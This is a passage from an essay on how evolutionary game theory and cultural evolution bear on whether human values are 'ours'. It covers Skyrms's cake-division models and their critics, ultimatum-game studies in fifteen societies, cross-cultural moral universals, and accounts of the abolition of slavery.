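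Occasional mistakes make things worse. A village of hare hunters will switch to hunting stag only if more than three quarters of them try it at about the same time, but a village of stag hunters will switch to hares if just over a quarter of them do. If mistakes are rare and independent, the village will therefore spend most of a very long history hunting hares.

The result changes if people tend to meet their own kind, which is called assortment. Suppose that with probability r a person's partner is certain to follow the same strategy as she does, and that otherwise she meets someone at random. A stag hunter's chance of meeting another stag hunter is then p + r(1 − p), so stag hunting spreads when

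4[p + r(1 − p)] > 3, or p > (3/4 − r)/(1 − r)

At r = 1/4 the threshold falls from 3/4 to 2/3, and at r = 1/2 to 1/2. Once r is above 3/4, stag hunting can spread from a single pair of stag hunters. These changes come from who hunts with whom, not from anyone in the village becoming more trusting or generous. Villagers may hunt with their relatives or live near people who learned from the same teacher.

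### Why do people divide things equally?

In Skyrms's best-known model, from his book *Evolution of the Social Contract*, two people divide a cake to which neither has a better claim. Each demands a share without knowing the other's demand. If the demands add up to no more than the whole cake, both get what they asked for. Otherwise, neither gets anything. *Bargaining with Neighbors* (Alexander and Skyrms 1999) reports that people who play this game in experiments always split the cake equally.

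Self-interest alone does not explain this. If Jack is sure that Jill will demand 10% of the cake, his best demand is 90%, and if she is sure that he will demand 90%, her best demand is 10%. Any two demands that add up to the whole cake are an equilibrium, meaning that neither person could gain by changing only their own demand.

To see which demands would spread, suppose that people can be modest (demand 1/3), fair (demand 1/2) or greedy (demand 2/3). If a share m of the population is modest and a share g is greedy, the average payoffs are

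modest: 1/3

fair: (1 − g)/2

greedy: 2m/3

Equal division is stable. In a population of fair people, who earn 1/2, a modest newcomer earns 1/3 and a greedy one earns nothing. Another stable state is a population that is half modest and half greedy. Both kinds then earn 1/3 on average, while a fair newcomer gets nothing from the greedy half and so earns only 1/4. No one in this population gains by being the only one to demand half, even though everyone would be better off if they all did.

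The population's starting mix of strategies determines which of these states it reaches. If a third of the people follow each strategy, greed dies out and the population ends up fair. If 45% are modest, 45% are greedy and only 10% are fair, the fair people do worst and disappear.

Alexander and Skyrms estimated the sizes of the basins for a cake of ten slices, using 100,000 starting populations chosen at random.

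| What people demand in the end | Share of starting populations |
|---|---|
| Everyone demands 5 | 62.2% |
| Some demand 4, others 6 | 27.5% |
| Some demand 3, others 7 | 8.8% |
| Some demand 2, others 8 | 1.5% |
| Some demand 1, others 9 | Less than 0.1% |

Cutting the cake into more or fewer slices made little difference, and between 57% and 63% of starting populations ended in equal division. Alexander and Skyrms admit that this falls short of an explanation. The figures also depend on the assumption that all starting populations are equally likely, and nobody knows where real populations started.

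In this game, unlike the stag hunt, rare mistakes favour the better outcome in the long run, because it takes more of them to upset equal division than to restore it. But this may take a very long time. Suppose that in a population of 10,000, two thirds demand four slices and the rest demand six. Someone who demands five will do better than those who demand four only if fewer than a fifth of the population demand six, so 1,334 of the people demanding six would have to try demanding five at once. Alexander and Skyrms say that one may well be dissatisfied with an explanation that "lives at infinity".

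Skyrms got a much stronger result by adding assortment. In the game with three demands, suppose everyone has an extra 1/5 chance of meeting her own type, so that r = 1/5. Greedy people now waste more of their meetings on each other, and the mixed population settles at 5/8 modest and 3/8 greedy. A fair newcomer earns

1/2 × [1/5 + 4/5 × 5/8] = 0.35

This is more than the 1/3 the others earn, so fairness spreads. Skyrms proves that with this much assortment, every population that contains any fair people will end up entirely fair. By the same arithmetic, any r above 1/6 is enough for a fair newcomer's strategy to start spreading.

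### Would the greedy put up with one another?

D'Arms, Batterman and Górny (1998), in *Game Theoretic Explanations and the Evolution of Justice*, asked what justifies this assumption. If people inherited their demands through their genes, relatives would often meet and make the same demand. But Skyrms wanted his explanation to work without genes, and he gave no evidence that we inherit a tendency to demand half a cake. If people choose their demands, it is hard to see why everyone would seek out their own type. Fair people gain from meeting each other, but modest people get 1/3 from anybody, so they have no reason to be choosy, and greedy people have reason to avoid each other.

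D'Arms and his colleagues ran their own simulations. When only the fair players sought each other out, some populations again ended up half modest and half greedy. When the greedy also avoided each other, the range of starting populations that led to this unfair outcome grew by roughly 67%. It grew by about another 13% when the simulation penalized players for being choosy, to reflect the effort of finding the right partner and the risk of ending up with nobody.

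We can see why it matters so much what the greedy do by calculating how well a fair newcomer would do in a stable mixture of modest and greedy people, who earn 1/3 each. All tendencies to seek or avoid one's own type have a strength of 0.2.

| Who is choosy? | Greedy share of the mixture | What a fair newcomer earns |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1/2 | 0.25 |
| Everyone meets their own type more often | 3/8 | 0.35 |
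| Only the fair meet their own type more often | 1/2 | 0.30 |
| The fair seek their own type, the greedy avoid theirs | 5/8 | 0.25 |

The newcomer succeeds only in the second row, where greedy people are left with only each other. In the last row, she meets fair people more often than she would by chance, but the mixture contains so many more greedy people that she does no better than if nobody were choosy.

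D'Arms and colleagues also doubted that the game resembles much in human life, because it needs a referee who takes the cake away if the players demand too much. They granted that meat can rot while hunters argue over it, and that a fight can do more harm than the meat is worth. But hunters usually know each other, so they can choose their partners, which brings back the problem of the greedy. A footnote adds that lions do not seem to share their prey equally, judging from the nature documentaries they had watched.

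In his reply, Skyrms showed that equal division remains stable under any rule that makes the most successful strategy grow, so that part of his result does not depend on the replicator equation. He also showed that small changes to the model with assortment do not change its outcome. But he conceded that large changes in who meets whom can, and that assuming this much assortment while the norm was evolving would need independent grounds. He wrote that his models "begin that story" but do not complete it. He suspected that the unfair mixture would break down again if people could find or avoid each other easily enough, although the critics had found that its basin only grew as they strengthened both tendencies.

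The better reply is that having fixed neighbours makes equal division more likely. Alexander and Skyrms put 10,000 players on a square grid, where each played the ten-slice game with her eight neighbours and then copied the most successful neighbour if that neighbour had done better than she had. More than 99.5% of starting populations ended in equal division, after about 16 generations on average. When each player had eight random partners in every round instead, only about 68% did.

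Fairness spreads outward from the edges of small groups of fair players. A fair player well inside such a group gets five slices from each of her eight neighbours, which makes 40. A greedy player just across a straight border demands six slices from each neighbour. He gets nothing from his three fair neighbours and at most 30 from the other five. The fair player facing him can get 35. Players along the border therefore copy the fair side, and the fair group grows.

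The grid model gives a reason why like would meet like, since people often learn from those who live nearby and then have to deal with them. But nobody on the grid can move. A greedy man who could leave whenever his neighbours became fair, and find modest people elsewhere, would be in the position that D'Arms and his colleagues described. So the model gives us some reason to expect fairness among people who can't easily get away from each other, but much less among people who can.

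### What motives would selection favour?

People can split a cake equally without caring about fairness. A man might demand half because he has a sense of justice, because he is afraid of getting nothing, or because his father always did. In *A Morality Evolutionary Game Theory Can Model*, Volkov discusses the complaint that evolutionary game theorists never specify what they are trying to explain. He suggests that they should try to explain moral emotions, understood in terms of what those emotions do. Economists have similarly modeled selection as acting on what people want, so that a motive spreads if people who have it tend to do well.

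In the simplest case of helping, one person can give up 1 unit of payoff to give another 3. If partners meet at random, those who never help earn more than those who do, so helping dies out even though everyone would be better off if everyone helped. If helpers are more likely than non-helpers to meet helpers, and r is the difference between those two probabilities, helpers earn 3r − 1 more than non-helpers, so helping spreads if r is above 1/3. Biologists use the same reasoning to explain why animals help their relatives. In *Altruism, Inclusive Fitness, and “The Logic of Decision”*, Skyrms (2002) treats this reasoning as a special case of calculating expected payoffs when encounters are not random.

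In 2013 the economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull asked what motive would lead people to act this way. Let π(x, y) be a person's own payoff if she does x and her partner does y. They found that selection favours someone who tries to make this quantity as large as possible:

(1 − κ) × π(x, y) + κ × π(x, x)

The first term is what she will actually get, and the second is what she would get if her partner acted as she does. κ is the weight she gives the second term. If κ is 0, she is selfish, and if κ is 1, she considers only what would happen if everyone acted as she does, which is roughly how Kant thought we should test our principles. Alger and Weibull called a person who weighs payoffs this way *Homo moralis*.

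If she helps, she loses 1 whatever her partner does, but if both of them help, each gains 2. Helping is therefore better by her lights when

(1 − κ) × (−1) + κ × 2 > 0

which simplifies to κ > 1/3. In the stag hunt, she joins the stag hunters if she expects more than (3/4 − κ)/(1 − κ) of the others to do so. Both conditions are the ones we had before, with κ in place of r.

Alger and Weibull showed that selection favours a κ equal to the assortment r when people cannot see each other's motives. Suppose that a new motive appears and leads the few people who have it to do x. With probability r, such a person meets someone with the same motive, who also does x. Otherwise she meets an ordinary member of the population, who does y. Her average payoff is therefore (1 − r)π(x, y) + rπ(x, x). This average determines whether her motive spreads, and it is also what someone whose κ equals r tries to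 maximise.

A woman with this motive cares what would happen if everybody acted as she does. She isn't calculating how many descendants she will leave, and she would go on caring if someone explained the mathematics to her. But how much weight she gives this concern depends on whom her ancestors dealt with. The weight may be large if they dealt mostly with close relatives, but it would be zero if they met strangers at random. Alger and Weibull's result therefore gives us some reason to expect a kind of morality, but little reason to expect it to extend to outsiders.

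Torsell, in *Egalitarianism and Evolution*, considers people who dislike inequality. His selfish players want as much of the cake as they can get. His fair-minded players value a division at

own share − α × (difference between the two shares)

where α measures how much the inequality bothers them. With a cake of 10 and α = 0.25, a fair-minded player who gets 7.5 while her partner gets 2.5 values this at 6.25, and the reverse division at only 1.25. Each player meets the same partner many times, learns from his past demands what to expect, and makes the demand that she thinks will turn out best by her own values. But what decides which type spreads is how much cake each gets. Torsell found that as long as the population contains some fair-minded people, they eventually replace the selfish ones.

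Much of this depends on the assumption that people learn during their lives. Which division each pair learns and how fast they learn it affect who ends up with more cake, and Torsell would not have found the result by looking only at equilibria. He reports that in an earlier model, a dislike of inequality could evolve when people knew what type of partner they were facing, but not reliably when they were unsure. Economists still dispute whether such a dislike explains how real people behave, and he does not claim to have shown that it does. His model counts against the idea that selfishness must always win in the end.

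### How many norms can be stable?

People who expect to meet again can reward and punish each other, so a huge range of norms can survive. Suppose Ann and Bea are neighbours who can help each other every morning. As before, helping lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 3. They have a norm about who should help when, and if either breaks it, both stop helping for good. The norm is stable if neither woman can gain by breaking it, which depends on how likely another morning is.

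| Norm | Ann's average | Bea's average | Stable if the chance of another morning is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both help every day | 2 | 2 | 33% |
| Both help every other day | 1 | 1 | 58% |
| Ann helps every day, Bea every other day | 0.5 | 2.5 | 77% |
| Nobody ever helps | 0 | 0 | Always stable |

Ann may well resent the third norm, but if she protests by refusing to help, she ends up with nothing. If she and Bea are likely enough to remain neighbors, she does better to put up with it.

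This is an instance of the folk theorem. Roughly, if people are patient enough and expect to keep meeting, an equilibrium can produce any possible combination of payoffs in which each person gets more than the lowest payoff the others could force on her. The norm does not have to be fair or even useful. A village could enforce a rule that everyone must wear a hat on Tuesdays, as long as people who went bareheaded lost their neighbours' help.

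The game theorist Ken Binmore builds his theory of fairness on this result. He argues that our ancestors faced infinitely many efficient equilibria, in which nobody could gain without someone else losing, and needed a way to settle on one. Binmore (2006) claims that fairness norms evolved to do this. For example, two hunters who both take equal sharing for granted can eat their meat while it is fresh instead of bargaining over it.

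Herbert Gintis objects in *Behavioral ethics meets natural justice* that the folk theorem's equilibria are not dynamically stable when several people are involved. For example, if ten families share a well and the water runs low, they may not know who took too much, and the arrangement can break down once they start punishing the wrong people. Gintis also rejects Binmore's view of people as self-regarding. He points to evidence of what he calls strong reciprocity, roughly a willingness to cooperate with others and to punish those who don't, even when doing so leaves one worse off.

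If Gintis is right, fewer norms can survive than the folk theorem suggests. But strong reciprocity does not favour good norms, because people who are willing to punish offenders even at a loss to themselves can also enforce a cruel rule. In theory, many different norms could last, so we have to study actual societies to find out which ones did.

### Is a basin under selection a basin under reflection?

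These models apply to any creatures, human or not, that have things to divide, are in roughly equal positions, and copy or inherit what works. Two species that have never met could therefore both come to split things equally. This weakens the claim that our sense of fairness is an arbitrary product of our history. The origin view does not depend on that claim, but its defenders can no longer assume that only humans would value fairness.

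The models explain how creatures might come to divide a cake equally, but not why they want cake. The Pebblesorters, who care about heaps of the right size, might divide their pebbles as fairly as we divide food and still want a world we would find empty. The result also depends on the players being in equal positions. If one species can take what it wants from another, they are not playing the game Skyrms described. He told Richard Marshall in an interview that he would not rest social contract theory on one game, because a real social contract is a "complex web" of norms and conventions.

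In these models, a strategy spreads because those who follow it get more, not because they have come to understand something. The 62% for equal division is therefore not evidence that reflection leads to fairness from many starting points, though someone who holds the convergence view might take it that way.

Selection and reflection can therefore move the same population in opposite directions. In the village where half the people are modest and half are greedy, everyone earns 1/3 and anyone who demands half earns 1/4, so selection keeps them there. But if the villagers held a meeting, they would quickly work out that they would all earn 1/2 if they all demanded half. They might agree to switch together, and once they had, nobody would gain by going back.

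Selection can also eliminate values that people endorse after reflection. In a town where strangers meet at random, everyone might become convinced, after long and careful thought, that people should help strangers. The few who never helped would earn more than the rest. If the young imitated the most successful people, helping would disappear even though no one had found a flaw in the argument for it.

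The man shares our history of selection, while the alien belongs to a solitary species that selection probably gave little interest in what would happen if everyone acted alike. Yet the alien, not the man, ends up with the values we would reach. Selection still matters to the convergence view because it helps determine where reflection starts and perhaps how willing people are to listen to criticism. Whether reflection then leads everyone to the same place depends on arguments and how people respond to them, which the replicator equation does not include.

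The size of a basin is no better a guide to value here than it was in the toy equation. In the stag hunt, three quarters of the possible starting points lead to hare hunting, which is worse for everyone than stag hunting. When people meet at random and can choose whether to help, every mixed population ends with nobody helping, which is also worse for everyone. Using Skyrms's models doesn't require treating basin size as a guide to value. Barrett (1999) and three co-authors say in their review of Skyrms's book that he aims to explain our ethical intuitions, not to justify them.

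Binmore thinks there is nothing left to justify. The philosopher John Mackie, who denied that there are objective values, called for an account of morality that draws on anthropology and game theory, and Binmore presents his theory as one. In his view, a fairness norm solves a coordination problem, much like a rule about which side of the road to drive on. Someone who knows how the norm works and asks whether it is *really* fair is like a driver who asks whether the left is really the correct side. Binmore does think some norms would have suited creatures like us better than others. He argues that people everywhere judge fairness roughly as Rawls did, by asking what they would agree to if they did not know whose place they would have, and that cultures differ mainly in how they weigh one person's gains against another's.

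This position is coherent for an antirealist, and it fits the origin view, since the norm has its claim on us because we use it. But Ann has a complaint about helping twice as often as Bea, whereas a driver has none about which side of the road she ends up on. Binmore can say that Ann is appealing to the standard of fairness that she and Bea apply to everything else, and that they could learn to live by a better arrangement. This reply works as long as that standard counts Ann's needs as much as Bea's. If the neighbourhood has come to give her needs half the weight of Bea's, the arrangement is fair by the only standard Binmore recognises. Ann could still ask why her needs should count for less, and he would have to answer that this is how people there compare them.

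## What does cultural evolution say about whose values ours are?

Ann might also ask how her neighbours came to give her needs half the weight of Bea's. Perhaps nobody decided to. Children may have learned it from adults, while newcomers went along with it and anyone who objected moved away. Researchers who study cultural evolution try to explain how such norms spread and last. *History as Evolution* (Nunn, 2022) gives their standard definition of culture, which covers the knowledge, technology, values, beliefs and norms that people can pass to one another and to later generations.

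If we acquire values this way, it is harder to say which are ours. A woman may owe her love of her children mostly to her genes, her habit of saying grace to her parents, and her distrust of soldiers to something she saw at nineteen.

### Whom do people copy?

A young man in a fishing village who wants to learn how to live could copy the man who catches the most fish. He may then copy that man's prayers as well as his nets, because he can't tell which of them brings in the fish. If he doesn't know who catches the most, he could copy the man everyone else listens to. Or he could do what most people do. Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich, who developed much of the theory of cultural evolution, call these habits biases towards success, prestige and conformity. As long as mistakes, inventions and contact with strangers keep supplying new variants, these biases can change a culture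 without anyone planning it.

Boyd and Richerson wrote a simple equation for conformity. Let p be the share of villagers who follow a norm, and let D measure how strongly learners favour the majority. The share in the next generation is then

p + D × p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

If D is 0.5, a norm that 60% of people follow reaches 62.4% in the next generation and passes 90% in the eighth. A norm that 40% follow dies out just as fast. Two villages that start at 51% and 49% will therefore end up with opposite norms, each followed by almost everyone in the village. Unlike the replicator dynamics, this equation has no term for how well people do, and it also has none for whether the norm is good.

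Conformity keeps the members of a group alike, so it also allows whole groups to compete. A group whose norms help it win wars or attract migrants may expand, and its neighbours may imitate it. ASU News' *Is human cooperativity an outcome of competition between cultural groups?* (2020) describes research on whether this is why people cooperate with strangers, for example by queueing at an airport check-in. Carla Handley and Sarah Mathew interviewed 759 people from four herding peoples in Kenya and found them readier to cooperate with members of another group if its norms were similar to their own. Competition between groups would explain this, but people may simply trust those who resemble them. Powers, van Schaik and Lehmann (2019), in *Cooperation in large-scale human societies*, report that researchers still disagree about whether individual self-interest could explain such cooperation.

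Competition between groups is also slow. Joseph Soltis, Boyd and Richerson used records of warfare in New Guinea to estimate that a norm would need at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread this way. Such competition favours whatever helps a group outlast its rivals, which may be honesty in trade or ferocity in battle.

### Do ideas change as people pass them on?

The anthropologist Dan Sperber thinks that people seldom copy ideas. Instead, they remember parts of what they hear and rebuild the rest from what they already know or expect. Suppose ten people, one after another, retell a story about a wolf that eats a girl. Each will make mistakes, but if most of them tend to give the girl a rescuer, the story will move towards a version with a rescuer, whatever the first teller said. Sperber calls such a version a cultural attractor. If each teller removes a fifth of the distance between the version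 she heard and the most memorable one, 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of the original distance is left after ten tellings. This can happen even if nobody prefers the memorable version or gains anything by telling it.

Norms can change in a similar way. The philosopher Shaun Nichols compared the rules in Erasmus's sixteenth-century book of manners for boys with today's manners. Rules against disgusting acts had survived more often than other rules, apparently because disgust makes a rule easier to remember and care about.

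A norm can settle at a cultural attractor without anybody asking whether it is right, whereas a reflective endpoint is what a person is left with after asking. Suppose a family never shares plates with its servants, and the rule has lasted because the thought of a stranger's spit disgusts people. If the daughter learns this and starts sharing plates, a rule that was stable while people merely passed it on has not survived her reflection. Her brother might learn the same thing and keep the rule because he worries about infection, a reason unrelated to why it lasted.

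Two peoples who have never met may share a norm because both thought it through, or because human memory and disgust shaped both traditions in the same way. The second possibility, like shared instincts, makes their agreement weaker evidence that they have discovered something.

### What did people in fifteen societies think was a fair offer?

In the late 1990s, researchers took a bargaining game called the ultimatum game to fifteen small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If she rejects it, neither gets anything. Players who cared only about money would accept any offer, so a proposer who expected this would offer as little as possible. Nearly all the earlier evidence had come from university students. Those in rich countries usually offer 40–45% on average and reject offers of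 20% about half the time.

In *“Economic man” in cross-cultural perspective* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2005), 564 pairs of players played once, without knowing who their partner was, for at least a day's wages in nearly every case.

| Society | Average offer | Offers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Lamalera whale hunters, Indonesia | 57% | Not comparable (the researcher showed responders invented offers) |
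| Aché, Paraguay | 48% | 0 of 51 |
| Au, Papua New Guinea | 43% | 8 of 30 |
| Tsimane, Bolivia | 37% | 0 of 70 |
| Hadza, Tanzania | 33% | 13 of 55 |
| Machiguenga, Peru | 26% | 1 of 21 |

People did not commonly offer as little as possible in any of the fifteen societies. In several, proposers offered more than they needed to, judging by what responders in their society would accept. But average offers ranged from about a quarter of the money to well over half. When Henrich ran the same game with students in Los Angeles, they offered 48% on average, almost twice what the Machiguenga offered.

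The researchers ranked the societies on how much people's livelihoods depended on cooperating outside the family, and on their exposure to markets, large settlements and complex politics. Together, the two rankings account for 47% of the variation in average offers between societies. For most of the rankings, the field workers stood in a line and swapped places until everyone was content with the order. Such rankings are rough, there were only fifteen societies, and Henrich and his colleagues say they could not tell what caused what. In a second round, published in 2010, they measured dependence on markets by the share of its food a household bought, and again found more equal offers where people bought more of their food.

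Neighbouring groups sometimes played very differently. The Achuar and the Quichua of Ecuador live side by side and often intermarry. The researcher paired players at random, regardless of group, so both groups faced the same mix of responders, yet Achuar players offered 43% on average and Quichua players 25%. In Mongolia, by contrast, Torguuds and Kazakhs made similar offers despite their very different histories.

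These results support the idea that people learn what to offer from those around them. But group membership accounts for only about 12% of the variation in individual offers. Most of the variation is between members of the same group, and the researchers could not explain it by age, sex, wealth or schooling. So we should be careful about speaking of "Machiguenga values" or "Hadza values" as if everyone in the group shared them.

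It is also hard to tell from the game what people value. Some Au players offered more than half and were refused. In their villages, anyone who accepts a large gift owes the giver a favour, which may come due at a bad time, so a responder may have refused to avoid that obligation. She and a student in Los Angeles could agree completely about fairness but disagree about what the offer meant. The Hadza and the Aché seem to differ more deeply. Aché hunters leave their catch outside the camp for others to find, and take care not to boast. Hadza hunters share meat mainly because they fear what will happen if they don't, and they sometimes wait until nightfall to sneak it into their huts.

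### Do sixty societies share the same moral values?

Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, looked for values that every society shares. They think morality consists of solutions to problems of cooperation, and they used game theory to identify seven ways of cooperating that they expected people everywhere to consider good. They then searched an archive of anthropologists' writings on sixty societies, including hunter-gatherer bands and modern states, and read 3,460 paragraphs that dealt with ethics or norms.

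| What people consider good | Societies with evidence of it |
|---|---|
| Respecting other people's property | 54 |
| Helping relatives | 47 |
| Helping one's group | 44 |
| Returning favours and injuries | 43 |
| Deferring to superiors | 35 |
| Being brave | 32 |
| Dividing disputed goods fairly | 9 |

They found 962 judgements about these kinds of behaviour, and 961 were favourable. The exception came from the island society of Chuuk, where one anthropologist wrote that people admired open theft because it showed the thief was not afraid. Seven other paragraphs on Chuuk said people there respected property.

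The low figure for fairness does not mean most societies reject it. Curry and his colleagues counted only cases in which dividing something settled or prevented a dispute, and excluded ordinary sharing. An independent coder who didn't know what they were testing often included sharing, so initial agreement on fairness was poor. Curry and his colleagues also found more of the seven values in societies for which the archive held more material, which suggests they missed many cases.

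But the near-perfect score for cooperation is weaker evidence than it seems. The phrase "property rights" was enough to count as approval of respecting property. Anthropologists may also have recorded only what they found notable. *Gods are watching and so what?*, a study of religion and cooperation, warns that databases built from such writings have systematic gaps and do not sample cultures representatively.

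In a comment published with the study, the psychologist Paul Bloom asked what could prove the theory wrong. Some of his utilitarian friends deny that family ties have special moral weight, and some anarchists reject deference to superiors. Curry and his colleagues accept that people may condemn cooperation when it gets in the way of larger cooperation, as when thieves loyally help one another rob a bank. This exception is reasonable, but it makes a counterexample harder to find.

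Bloom also objected that people moralise about much besides cooperation, such as sex and the treatment of corpses. Outrage at a man having sex with a pig, for example, is hardly about a failure to cooperate. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* also criticises the theory for neglecting disgust. Curry and his colleagues tested only whether people approve of cooperation, and people could approve of it everywhere and still have other moral values. Their results therefore don't establish the claim, made in a popular summary by TVOL (2018), an online magazine about evolution, that morality is "always and everywhere a cooperative phenomenon".

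In 2024, Mark Alfano, Marc Cheong and Curry extended the study to 196 more societies by using a computer to count words connected with each of the seven values. They again found most of the values in most societies, with small differences between regions. Counting words makes it possible to cover more societies, but it relies on the same archive and can't show what a writer meant by a word.

Both studies give good evidence that people in very different societies care about relatives, allies, debts and possessions. They give much less reason to think that people would agree about what to do. Curry and his colleagues recorded whether a society held a value, but not how much weight people gave it. They had the impression that some societies put family before group while others did the reverse, and that revenge was a duty in some places but gave way to solidarity in others. They also noted that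 societies differed over who could own what, including whether people could own other people. People in a slaveholding town might all agree that stealing is wrong, and might hang a man for helping a slave escape because they considered it theft.

### Which of your origins are you?

Someone who says human values matter because they are ours could mean only the values that nearly all societies share. That would avoid favouring one culture over another, but it would protect little of what people want to preserve, since a future of loyal clans in endless blood feuds could include most of the seven values. Or she could include what her own culture has added, but then she has to explain why those additions are ours in a way that the Hadza's are not.

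The same problem comes up within one life. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to have children.

| What she takes as the source of her values | What it favours |
|---|---|
| Success in natural selection | As many lasting descendants as possible |
| The feelings she inherited | Sex, and love for any children she has |
| Her culture | Two children, once she has a career |
| Her own life | No children, because she brought up four younger brothers |

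All four helped to make her who she is, so she can't settle the question by asking which value has its origin in her.

In *Which Of Your Origins Are You?*, the economist Robin Hanson asks which of the influences that made us we should embrace and which we should reject as errors. Most people never have to decide, because the values they pick up from those around them are good enough for ordinary choices. But people who think about the far future face choices that no human culture has prepared them for. A person could accept every influence on her, including which argument she happened to hear first. Or she could see herself as a product of natural selection, on genes and on culture, and keep only the values that will help her descendants last. Hanson finds no principled place to stop between these extremes, and he leans towards the second because he finds the first hard to accept.

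One of Hanson's readers replied with a choice between two futures. In the first, our descendants are mindless rodents that aliens like and carry all over the galaxy. In the second, they are intelligent people, but few in number and confined to Earth. The rodents do far better by the standard of natural selection, but the reader expects Hanson to choose the people. Another reader saw nothing inconsistent in admitting that one's values are an accident of biology and upbringing and still applying them to strange futures.

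Hanson is right that no sharp line separates people's values from their errors, but people can reject some of their attitudes without one. A man who learns that he distrusts redheads because one bullied him at school can give up his distrust without a theory of his whole self, by asking whether it makes sense given the other things he believes and cares about. Asking this is reflection, so someone who holds the origin view may need reflection to tell which values are hers.

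### Are our values drifting?

Hanson has another reason for giving weight to natural selection. He argues that people once lived in many small cultures, and that war, famine and disease destroyed those whose norms served them badly. Today there are fewer distinct cultures, peace and wealth let cultures survive even with bad norms, and activists and fashions change norms quickly. He thinks our values have therefore begun to drift away from what would keep a culture going, and his main example is falling birth rates.

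A small model shows how this could happen. Suppose that random changes push a norm up or down with strength σ, while selection pulls it back with strength k towards the level at which a culture does best. In the long run, its typical distance from that level is

σ / √(2k)

If selection becomes a hundred times weaker, this distance grows tenfold. If random changes also become twice as strong, it grows twentyfold in total. The estimate of 500 to 1,000 years from New Guinea suggests that selection (k) was weak even when groups fought often, although disease or famine might act faster.

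Hanson warns that civilisations may go on rising and falling indefinitely unless we find ways to adapt other than mass death and fragmentation. He thinks groups like the Amish, who have many children and keep apart from outsiders, may replace the present culture. One reader of Hanson's blog thinks this is a naive extrapolation that will fail within decades. The Amish population could grow for a long time, but that depends on young people staying, cheap land and a tolerant state.

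Even if Hanson is right about the future, a value that leads a culture to disappear need not be bad. A peaceful people may lose its land to a violent one. But drift does threaten the idea that "our values" are a fixed set to preserve. If the phrase means whatever our culture values at the time, we can never lose our values to drift. If it means what our ancestors valued, we have already lost many of them, including some that permitted slavery.

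### Did people turn against slavery because they thought about it?

Britain banned its slave trade in 1807 and passed an act in 1833 to end slavery in most of its empire. Today almost nobody defends slavery in public. If reflection ever leads people to better values, it seems to have done so here. But countries may also change their norms because they can afford to, because a stronger country makes them, or because they copy a country they admire.

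The historian Eric Williams argued in 1944 that Britain turned against slavery once its sugar colonies had begun to decline. Later historians, especially Seymour Drescher, replied that the colonies were still profitable when Britain banned the slave trade. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated that Britain's campaign against the trade cost it nearly 2% of its national income a year for sixty years, which greed doesn't explain. But Britain then used its navy to press Brazil to stop importing slaves, and the southern United States gave up slavery only after losing a war. Many governments that later banned slavery did so under foreign pressure or to look civilised, so their agreement isn't independent. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem, and Curry and his colleagues chose their sixty societies partly to reduce it.

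In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell argue that wealth and safety play a large part in widening people's moral concern. They think evolution gave us a flexible moral psychology, not one that can care only about our own group. Where disease, raids and hunger are common, people grow up wary of strangers, but in safer places they can extend their concern to them. They can then notice that they treat people differently for no good reason, and change their norms. On this account, reflection produced the change, but only because conditions allowed it, and a long famine could undo the change.

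This gives some support to the convergence view, but it is hard to tell whether people became kinder because they understood more or because kindness became easier. A rich man who forgives a debt may have come to see how the debtor suffers, or he may not miss the money. The campaign against slavery is better evidence of growing understanding than most cases because it cost Britain so much. Still, much of the cost fell on people who had no vote, and Parliament paid the slave owners £20 million and the slaves nothing.

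Philip Kitcher describes ethics as a social technology in *The Ethical Project* (2011). Our ancestors lived in small bands and cared about one another, but not reliably, and their failures to respond to each other's needs led to constant quarrels. They invented norms to deal with this problem. People can improve a norm, like any tool, so that it does its job better, and Kitcher thinks moral progress consists in such improvements, not in discovering moral truths that were there all along. Ending slavery was progress because slavery was an enormous failure to respond to the needs of slaves. On his view, a moral claim counts as true if people would keep it as they went on making progress.

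But slave owners could also have reduced quarrels by frightening their slaves into silence. Kitcher can answer that this would hide the problem without solving it, because the slaves' needs would still go unmet. That is a good answer, but it assumes their needs matter. An owner might say that norms exist to keep order, and we could not refute him just by describing what norms did for our ancestors. Kitcher's later work puts more weight on conversation. He wants people to settle moral questions by talking with everyone the outcome affects, using the best available information and making a real effort to understand each other.

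Elizabeth Anderson, who has written several essays on abolition, doubts that the powerful would have reached the right conclusion about slavery by thinking harder. Many slave owners did think about it, and used their learning to defend it. Power made this easy, because they rarely had to listen to anyone they harmed. In her account, people changed their minds when others forced them to pay attention. Campaigners sent petitions and refused to buy sugar, and slaves ran away, went to court and rebelled. A planter could tell himself that his slaves were content, but this became much harder to believe after tens of thousands rebelled in Jamaica in 1831. Anderson also thinks people learned from emancipation by seeing how former slaves lived when they were free.

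Anderson's account seems to me the best of the three, because it explains how so many educated people could consider slavery for so long without rejecting it. It also makes power and reflection less opposed as explanations. Pressure can simply make people obey, as it did when the southern states lost the war, but it can also make them look at facts they had avoided. If a planter's daughter first opposed slavery because of a revolt, and still opposed it after reading the best defences of it, the revolt explains why she began to reflect on slavery but doesn't explain her conclusion.

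Reflection also depends on culture in more ordinary ways. *What Makes Us Smart* (Henrich and Muthukrishna, 2023) argues that cultural evolution has shaped political, legal and scientific institutions that help groups reason well. Someone who presents a petition to Parliament or cross-examines a witness uses methods that people built up over centuries. So we can't remove culture from a person to see where reflection alone would take her. A defender of the convergence view can accept this, but she then has to hope that different cultures would develop similarly good ways of arguing.

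### Why do so few beliefs kill the people who hold them?

Slavery lasted for thousands of years partly because the people who passed on the belief in it were seldom the people it hurt. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit generalizes from cases like this in *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*. Ideas vary, and some spread better than others, but until recently they could spread only through living people, so a cake recipe that killed the cook would not become popular. An ideology can harm its believers to some extent, and it can last a long time if it directs most of the harm at outsiders, but if it kills too many believers, nobody is left to spread it.

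The Xhosa of southern Africa came close to this. In 1856, when disease was already killing their herds, a young woman named Nongqawuse prophesied that if they killed their cattle and destroyed their grain, their ancestors would rise and drive out the British. The Xhosa killed about 400,000 cattle, and within a year or so about 40,000 people had starved. Kulveit says nobody believes the prophecy now, and compares it to a disease that kills its victims before they can infect anyone else.

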